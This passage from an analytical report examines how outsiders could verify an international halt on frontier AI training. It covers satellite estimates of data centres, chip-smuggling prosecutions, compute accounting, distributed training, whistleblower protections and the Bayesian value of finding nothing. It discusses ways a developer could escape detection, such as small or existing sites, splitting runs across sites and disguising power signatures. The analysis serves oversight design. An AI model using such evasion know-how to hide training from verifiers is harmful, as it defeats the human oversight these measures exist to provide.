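The method also works outside the United States, where permits may not be public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. By June 2025 one building was complete, and a satellite image showed coloured streaks from the fans on its cooling towers, a sign that they were turning. Later images showed water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside a second building. Epoch estimated that by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. But Epoch also relied on company disclosures and a published figure for how many of the area's server racks were in use, which a secret project would not provide.

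Epoch AI published a report on the Horinger data center in November 2026, 17 months after the first building began operating. According to Epoch's *AI data centers*, the site has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How much Epoch covers and how far it may be wrong

Epoch began by tracking 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now tracks 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On 6 November 2026 it estimated its coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate. Epoch derives that total from chip sales, which it estimates from financial reports and analysts' figures because exact numbers are often unavailable, according to The Decoder's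 *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

The 45% refers to computing capacity, not the number of sites. Epoch looks for the biggest data centres first and acknowledges that it may be missing many below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant share of the world's chips.

For the sites it covers, Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If it reports 130 MW, the true figure will usually be between about 93 and 182 MW. When Epoch compared the cooling model with other evidence, the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But Epoch had used some of those values to adjust the model, so the model may be less accurate on a new site.

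Epoch also reports that it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and so first calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for the building's size. Its model does not work on a standard Amazon design that has no obvious fans outside, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Outsiders can repeat Epoch's arithmetic more easily than its image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells companies access to it.

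None of these figures measures the share of hidden sites that are detected. Citizen Lab's map of Hacking Team's customers could be checked against the company's leaked client list, but nobody has published a list of secret AI data centres for checking Epoch's findings.

### How large a forbidden run would be

Whether satellite images could reveal a forbidden run depends mainly on its size. The time a run takes is:

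time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that rate achieved)

The table again uses 10^15 FLOP per second as an H100's speed, but with the developer achieving 40% of this instead of half. The power figures are based on 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling. The smaller run is at the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, and the larger is 500 times that. The costs are based on Epoch's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for a complete data centre.

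| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate achieved | 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second | 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Duration | 29 days | 145 days |
| Power | 1.3 MW | 130 MW |
| Approximate cost of the site | $40 million | $4 billion |

The durations are rough. At 30% utilization instead of 40%, the smaller run would take 39 days. Epoch believes that most frontier developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast, so either run could take as little as half the time shown. Less efficient chips would need more power. Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power to match one H100, so the larger run would need about 210 MW there.

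*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 MW. The number has probably risen since. The larger run needs 13 times that much power, so an investigator would have a few hundred candidates at most and could rule out many of them by size. A new site this large also takes a long time to build. The first building at Horinger began operating 20 months after land clearing started, and it had only about a third of the power the larger run needs. Investigators would therefore have had several chances to photograph the site before training began.

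The smaller run needs about an eighth of 10 MW, roughly the electricity used by 1,200 American homes, so its site would not appear among the 500. An existing building could hold the chips, leaving no construction to photograph. Even if a satellite image included the building, its size would not distinguish it from many ordinary businesses.

The larger run will also become harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 145 days would need about 32 MW. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Outsiders trying to detect the training of equally capable models would have to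 find smaller sites every year.

### What the chip-smuggling cases reveal

There has not yet been a training halt for outsiders to monitor, but there is a record of breaches of American restrictions on AI chip sales to China. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips there, and prosecutors and journalists have uncovered several schemes to evade this requirement.

On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not require a licence, and then had freight companies send them on to China. One order was for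 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed that they went to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The indictment also cites bank records, and prosecutors say Lui's company received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in 2024.

A standard H100 server holds eight chips. At the price of that order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips. The true number is uncertain because some of the servers contained older chips, but it is probably several times what the smaller run would need.

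According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, so the charges came roughly two to four years later. A developer with 1,000 of the chips could have finished the smaller run more than 20 times in two years.

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and accused the group of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* names OBON, a company in Bangkok, as the buyer on paper. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from genuine servers, then put the labels on dummies. One of the three, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty.

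American officials argue that Nvidia should have been suspicious because OBON lacked the 100 MW of data-centre space its purchases required. All the AI data centres operating in Thailand amounted to only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan is not a "red flag". That is a fair answer while a buyer is waiting for a building, but less convincing if the chips have been in the country for a year and nobody can say where they are. A private researcher with sales records and a list of sites like Epoch's could also compare chip purchases with data-centre space, which is one of the more promising ways to find undeclared chips.

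Journalists have also looked for the chips at their destination. Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to find plans for dozens of data centres in western China that could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The plans show that the operators expected to get the chips, but not that the chips had arrived. According to Engadget, Bloomberg later reported that American officials now believe smugglers have brought at least 115,000 into China.

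The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would be enough for several of the smaller runs at once but not for the larger one, while several hundred thousand would be enough for both.

Enforcement has since widened. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of a newer Nvidia chip, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* in Tom's Hardware. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* in EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the US Commerce Department would require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries but exempt some American companies.

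These cases are encouraging in that moving thousands of chips leaves records with suppliers, shippers and banks, which can expose a scheme long afterwards. But the detailed evidence in the Lui case came from bank records and emails, which a campaign group could not have demanded. As with Blue Coat's devices in Syria, prosecutors also don't have to show what anybody did with the hardware.

### Training inside a known data centre

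A developer could also break a halt at a known site that is allowed to operate. The chips there need cooling whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and even a perfect measurement of the site's power use would not show which they were doing.

Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a data centre, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies under secret terms. The data centres it tracks typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a change in activity may not be significant. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch. The larger run would occupy 9% of that capacity, and the smaller run less than 0.1%.

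For the same reason, nobody could have confirmed OpenAI's pauses in 2026 by satellite. The company was still serving its customers, so images of the Abilene site would probably have shown the fans running before, during and after each pause.

More detailed power measurements might help, because training models and serving customers can draw power in different patterns. Researchers have studied whether these patterns reveal what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult to determine when the operator is trying to mislead the observer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that such measurements are too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training is taking place.

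Scher and Thiergart describe a more thorough approach, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of what every chip has done, and a verifier checks samples of it, for instance by rerunning some of the recorded work. The aim is to show that the chips had too little unexplained time to carry out a forbidden training run.

The verifier would need very precise accounting to rule out the smaller run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides about 348 million chip-hours in 145 days, and the smaller run needs about 700,000, or 0.2%. If the verifier could explain 99% of the chip-hours, the remaining 1% would be enough for five such runs. The larger run would use all the chip-hours, so even rough accounting should reveal it.

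Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use, and checks that use security features in the chips themselves. A verifier needs to be inside the data centre to use any of these methods, and Baker and colleagues warn that the methods still need substantial research before states could rely on them. One sensor for every chip could mean making and installing millions of devices. A sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave more chip time unexplained.

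### Training across several sites

Developers usually train a large model in one or a few data centres, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Distributed training divides the work between separate sites and reduces how much the sites need to communicate. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, though it connected them with its own fast network. Researchers have trained smaller models over slower connections.

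A large training run could take place without a large building if it were divided among many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s at 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, too little for power use to be a useful clue. They suppose, for illustration, that dividing the run raises its cost by 30%, and judge that a government determined to break an agreement would pay it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well distributed training will work at this scale.

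Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs. Data centres are far more numerous, and over 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote, so inspectors who started with buildings would spend much of their time at irrelevant ones.

Scher later helped write MIRI's draft agreement, which banned distributed training above its limits. But the agreement's definition of a chip cluster that owners must register made the ban hard to enforce, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledges. MIRI simulated such training and proposed that the definition also take account of the chips' memory. It estimates that with this change, a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much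 and need five times as many sites.

MIRI concludes that such an operation would be unlikely to stay secret. Governments would already have located most existing chips, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Technicians would also have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of small installations, and any of them might report what they had seen.

The conclusion seems reasonable if governments have located most of the chips. But MIRI's simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and the full research report had not yet appeared when MIRI published the post. MIRI also has an interest in showing that its own agreement would work.

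MIRI is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart mainly because it assumes that the agreement, with its register of chips, is in force. Private researchers have no such register today. If they found a 6 MW data centre, they would have no reason to connect it with 19 others.

### Which methods need a state

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training and data centres. Five do not need the suspected country's consent: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper classifies these as methods for governments, but private researchers can use part of each. For all five except whistleblowers, the table compares what private researchers can obtain with what an authority could.

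| Evidence | Private researchers | A government or inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Commercial satellite pictures, some drone footage | Military satellites as well |
| Electricity | Permits, visible substations, announcements by grid operators | Meter readings and grid records |
| Trade | Commercial shipping databases, leaked or published orders | Full customs records, checks on buyers |
| Money | Company reports, public tenders | Bank records, reports of suspicious payments |
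| Activity of the chips | What the operator chooses to disclose | Logs, sensors and inspections, if the law or an agreement allows them |

Meter readings would be much better than counting fans. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an observer who knew how much energy a data centre received could estimate roughly how many operations its chips had performed. They caution that these estimates may catch only large violations. They also find that all five methods are poor at detecting breaches that depend on what software the chips are running, and at finding sites that someone has worked hard to hide.

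Private researchers could get more from their evidence by combining it. A short forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes a public system modelled on anti-money-laundering checks that would link company registers, procurement notices, shipping data, building permits and electricity use. The author calls the idea "very raw" and took the list of possible data sources from GPT. Still, the comparison between OBON's purchases and Thailand's data centres suggests that the approach is sound, since a shipment or a building may look ordinary until someone notices that the two do not match.

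Baker and colleagues are less hopeful about public evidence. They list six methods that might each verify compliance with limits on AI computing, and they count satellite images and open-source information only as supplements because a determined state could evade them. Three of the six methods rely on features in the chips or devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider well-resourced states that want to conceal a violation, but a company with investors, landlords and published accounts would find it harder to hide a large site.

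Public images have been useful in nuclear monitoring even when they did not settle whether anyone broke a rule. Wasil and colleagues report that the Open Nuclear Network, a private group, used commercial satellite pictures to identify new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses such pictures to check what states declare and to plan its inspections. An image of an undeclared AI data centre could likewise give inspectors a reason to visit. Without inspectors, the researchers who found the data centre could publish its location and approximate power, but they would need someone inside to learn what the chips were doing.

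## Insiders and leaks as evidence of secret AI training

Spyware investigators can examine an infected phone even if nobody at the vendor talks. A forbidden training run in a known data centre may come to light only if a staff member reports it, but quite a few people might be in a position to do so. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors credited on six leading models, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Because some companies publish no such list, the researchers estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. Perhaps a few hundred of these are essential to building the most advanced models.

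### From a suspicion to a claim others can test

An engineer on the training team can see how many chips a run uses and how long it has lasted. A technician at the data centre can see that the chips are working but may not know what they are computing, and a safety tester may receive a finished model without learning how much computing it took. Company habits also affect who knows about a run. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company ran on the messaging service Slack and hardly used email, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative. A large run would be hard to hide from colleagues who share the same channels, unless managers moved the discussion to private ones.

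The engineer's report is most useful if it includes numbers. Suppose she says that her employer ran 20,000 H100s for 60 days during a halt. If the chips achieved 40% of their top speed, the run used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. It would also have needed about 26 MW. Outsiders can compare these figures with the site's estimated power and the company's known chip purchases. If the building has only 10 MW, she is mistaken or lying. If it has 100 MW, her claim is possible, but investigators would still need documents or a second witness.

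Screenshots of a job log are easy to forge. The best test is whether they match facts that the investigator knows and a forger does not. Amnesty checked the Intellexa files this way. METR's staff at Anthropic have seen data on training and computing power, so they might recognise a false log. But their confidentiality terms might prevent them from explaining publicly why it is false. A detailed document also endangers its source, because only a few people may have had access to it.

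The engineer must then choose whom to tell. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, about 75% of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its 2021 financial year had first raised their concerns internally. Internal reporting works well if senior managers did not know about the run. If they ordered it, an internal report gives them time to restrict access or delete the logs. A journalist can publish the engineer's account but cannot force the company to produce its records, whereas some public authorities can.

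### Whom the law protects in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk, with reasonable cause, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or international bodies. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

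Secret training does not in itself violate SB 53, so the engineer would need other grounds. But the law forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced a safety pause and kept training, its announcement might break that rule, though a court would have to decide. Any employee, covered or not, could then report the violation to a government agency under California's general whistleblower law.

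*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes several weaknesses in the law's protection. It applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, though the employee can also sue. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders don't know how many people have made reports.

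The European Union goes further. Its AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2026. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and relatives as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The European AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, has accepted anonymous reports through an online channel since November 2025.

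The AI Act also requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. An employee could therefore report an undeclared run as a breach. But the duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so it may not cover models that a company never releases. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for military or national security purposes.

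American federal law has no equivalent yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that this standard suits AI better than California's threshold of 50 casualties. An employee who suffered retaliation could be reinstated and receive double back pay, but the bill offers no reward for reporting.

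Accounts differ on whether the bill covers contractors. Legal 500 says it does, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), possibly including parts of SB 53.

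Staff of secret government projects have the least protection. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants but not employees of intelligence agencies such as the CIA, who have narrower channels to inspectors general and congressional committees. None of these channels permits an American official to give classified information to a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

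### The whistleblower article in MIRI's draft

Article X of MIRI's draft agreement would close most of these gaps on paper. It would protect employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers who provide credible information in good faith about hidden chips, undeclared data centres or forbidden training. It would also protect their families and close associates. Non-disclosure agreements could not stop whistleblowers from reporting, and a state that punished them would violate the agreement. States would have to offer asylum and safe passage. The agreement's technical body would run confidential channels that allow anonymous reporting.

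Scher and colleagues included these provisions because nuclear safeguards do not protect informants from retaliation by their own governments. They cite two American laws as precedents for asylum. A 1949 law allowed up to 100 people a year, plus their immediate families, to settle for intelligence reasons, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They mention cash rewards as an option but warn that governments might see these as paying citizens to defect.

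A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Another version, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, which would remove that veto if the council had enough other members.

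Another provision could frighten informants away. The technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered, but also keep informants' identities secret. A Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese project would need to know which rule took priority, because the details of her report might identify her.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers a more cautious design in which potential informants would go to a neutral place and each answer as little as one yes-or-no question. Organisers would combine the answers before releasing them. A suspected government could still hide the project from these people, choose loyal staff or threaten their relatives beforehand. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that whistleblower schemes can help verify open academic research but not military or secret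 government projects. Scher and colleagues hope that insiders will supply information from military facilities, where foreign intelligence may fail.

### What has come out of AI developers since 2024

The deliberate reports have mostly concerned safety, contracts and the treatment of staff, and none of those described here revealed a secret training run. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A month later the Washington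 Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment contracts.

Reporting can put an insider's job at risk even when it is lawful. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) describes an allegation that Meta fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with a Senate inquiry. Their disclosures were about child safety, but an engineer deciding whether to report a training run would notice the alleged firings.

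Leaks to the press have revealed more about training. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI project called Strawberry, which aimed to improve models' reasoning, two months before the company released the first result, o1-preview. In August The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a model called Orion. That report was only partly new, because OpenAI had announced in May that it had begun training its next frontier model.

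Accidents and careless sharing have also exposed unreleased models. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model online resembling those of the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and said Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2. In March 2026 Fortune found a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a data store that Anthropic had left open to the public. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model, and announced it less than two weeks later. The attack on Hugging Face drew attention to another unreleased system. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the models involved was an advanced internal prototype.

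Reuters, the anonymous user and Fortune each revealed ordinary commercial training that the developer had not yet announced. Developers had shared two of the models with customers, and nobody faced punishment for training them. A company hiding an illegal training run would tell fewer people and guard its files more carefully. Apart from the unconfirmed account of Huawei's Pangu model, no insider is publicly known to have exposed training that a developer meant to conceal permanently.

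### Whether large secrets come out

It is often said that a large secret project cannot stay secret for long. Three weapons programmes show how long it can take.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. By the highest estimates, the programme employed 60,000 people at its peak, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of these institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and was the first senior insider to describe the programme to a Western government. The British and Americans raised his account privately with Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, an official more senior than Pasechnik, left for the United States the same year.

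An accident had given outsiders a much earlier clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while the American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered the Soviet explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in 1988. Four years later he led a team to the city, where they interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military compound, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. In November 1994 Meselson and his colleagues published their conclusion that anthrax had escaped from the compound. They could reach it without access to the laboratory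 because the leak had killed people outside, but a secret training run might harm nobody and so leave no such evidence.

Israel started building its nuclear complex at Dimona in about 1958, with French help. American spy planes photographed the site, and in December 1960 newspapers identified it as a reactor. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion said it was for peaceful purposes. American scientists visited several times in the 1960s but never saw the underground plant that extracted plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, secretly took about 60 photographs inside. Nuclear scientists questioned him and studied the pictures before the Sunday Times published his account in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. American intelligence had long believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu provided public evidence of the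 programme's scale. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the weapons did not violate it.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which the group called a fuel production plant. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, used commercial satellite images to identify it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. The opposition group often receives credit for the discovery, but American intelligence apparently already knew of the site, and some journalists have reported that Israel supplied the information. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because it had not brought nuclear material there.

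| Programme | Start | First public suspicion or identification of the site | First known insider evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975, when the ban took effect | 1980, after about 5 years | October 1989, after 14 years 7 months; given in private |
| Dimona | About 1958 | December 1960, after 2–3 years | October 1986, after about 28 years |
| Natanz | About 2000–2001 | August 2002, after 1–2 years | None publicly confirmed |

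In the Soviet and Israeli cases, outsiders had good reason for suspicion many years before an insider told them what was happening. This supports Harack and colleagues' doubts about relying on insiders in secret state projects. Such delays are far longer than a training run, which can finish within months. The table can include only programmes that eventually came to light, so it cannot show what share of large secrets come out, and the typical delay may be longer than these cases suggest.

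### What would change the odds for AI

An insider can report a breach only if she knows that the work is forbidden, and a developer could divide the work so that few people understood all of it. Many people in the Soviet programme worked under cover stories about vaccines or pest control. Managers of a forbidden training run could likewise tell data-centre staff that the chips were serving customers, and tell researchers that the authorities had approved the run.

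Scher and colleagues expect that some people on a secret project would fear superintelligent AI themselves and want to report it. Others might stay silent because they believed that a rival country was cheating and that their own had to keep up. Employees who own shares in a developer could also lose a great deal of money if its main project were shut down. OpenAI's stock-based pay rose to $4.4 billion in 2024, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. But researchers often move between competing companies, so a developer can't count on everyone who knows about a project to stay.

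Punishment deters people most where they cannot leave the country or rely on a court. Mordechai Vanunu was abroad when he disclosed Israel's nuclear weapons program, and he still went to prison. A company employee in California risks her job and an expensive lawsuit, which is serious but much less frightening than prison. Insiders are therefore more likely to expose secret training at a private American company than at a military laboratory in any country.

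The chance of a leak also depends on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing the project in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one talks within a year is then 39% with 500 people and 5% with 50. The true rate is unknown and was probably far lower in the Soviet Union, where a programme of tens of thousands of people produced one senior defector in its first 14 years under the ban.

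AI could reduce the number of people who need to understand a secret training project by doing more of the research. This is an inference, because nobody has documented a secret project staffed largely by AI, and faster research does not necessarily mean fewer researchers. But if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and monitored the training, a developer might need only a few dozen trusted people who understood the project. Builders and technicians would still have to install the chips, and they could report an undeclared site without knowing what it was for.

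## How much an absence of findings proves

Suppose a training halt has lasted a year and no researcher, journalist or insider has reported a breach. Either everyone has complied, or someone has cheated without being caught. How much the lack of reports should reassure a government depends on how likely it thought a breach was beforehand and how good outsiders are at finding one.

### The arithmetic of silence

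Let p be the chance of a breach before anyone has looked, and d the chance that outsiders would detect a breach if there were one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of a breach given no finding is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

If p is 20%, then 20 of every 100 halts involve a breach. If d is 30%, outsiders catch six of those 20 and miss 14. Of the 94 halts with no finding, 14 involved a breach, or about 15%, which is only slightly below the original 20%. If d is 90%, outsiders miss only two, and the chance that a halt with no finding involved a breach falls to about 2.4%.

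The table gives the chance of a breach after silence for other values. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance beforehand | d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |

Rival governments may well start near the bottom row. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

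A government can also calculate the d it needs from the risk it will accept. If it starts with a 20% estimate that a breach has occurred and would tolerate a 10% chance of an undetected breach, it needs a d of about 56%. Lowering that chance to 1% requires a d of about 96%.

The formula assumes that somebody has investigated. If nobody has examined a country's data centres or spoken to its engineers, d is close to zero and an absence of findings proves almost nothing.

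### Evidence that could set d

The value of d varies, because a large new site is much easier to find than a small run in an existing building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes one test in which a classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test didn't assume that any of the owners were hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, but can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

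Chip records provide more evidence. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. But 78% would be the wrong value for d, because a violator could use the untraced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A thousand chips would be enough for a training run at the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

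The spyware record is a poor guide to how likely investigators are to detect a secret training run. Citizen Lab's map included about two-thirds of the countries that were then Hacking Team customers, but its investigators could probe the company's servers over the internet. A secret training run needn't have any server that outsiders can reach.

Direct tests would be better. A developer could agree to let researchers estimate from outside when it had trained large models over the past year, then compare their estimates with its logs. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would make a good first case. To test whether researchers can find secret sites, a government could set up a decoy and see who found it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that testers use threat models agreed in advance, disclose their funding and report confidence intervals. Testers would also have to withhold some details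 that could help cheats avoid detection.

Access can greatly raise d. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method that needs an electricity meter at the site, taking at least two readings a second. When chips train a model together, their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which the method looks for in five-minute windows. It worked against most of the techniques tested for hiding training, and the other techniques made training slower or less effective. This result is more hopeful than Baker and colleagues' view that power measurements are too coarse, but it covers a narrower case, in which the operator has declared that the chips are running existing models.

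Even a weak test can detect a long training run. Suppose a developer disguised its training so well that the test flagged only 2% of windows, compared with 1% when the chips were doing permitted work. A run of 145 days contains 41,760 windows, so it would set off about 835 alarms instead of 418. That difference is far too large to be chance if the windows are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, because a trick that works once may keep working. A verifier also couldn't treat any one alarm as proof, because permitted work sets off alarms too.

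A d of 90% has a loose precedent. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. But this is a target, and the agency uses inspectors, seals and cameras at sites that states have declared to pursue it. The paper applies the same figure to undeclared enrichment plants, which seems optimistic.

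### Exposure before and after the model exists

Suppose a breach has a 50% chance of exposure within a year, at a steady rate. The chance of exposure within t months is then:

1 − 0.5^(t/12)

The estimated chance of a finding before the developer finishes the model is about 25% for a five-month run and about 5% for a 29-day run.

Outsiders have longer to notice the project if the developer needs a new building. If construction takes 20 months and the chance of exposure is the same throughout, the chance that somebody exposes the project before a five-month training run ends is about 76%. A developer that uses an existing data centre avoids the added risk from construction.

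An absence of findings also becomes stronger evidence of compliance over time. With p at 20%, the chance of an undetected breach is about 16% when the five-month run ends, 11% after a year and 3% after three years. The last figure is reassuring, but by then the forbidden model would have been finished for more than two years. It may also be too low, because the rate of exposure might fall as companies delete logs and staff move on. In some past secret weapons programmes, more than a decade passed before an insider spoke.

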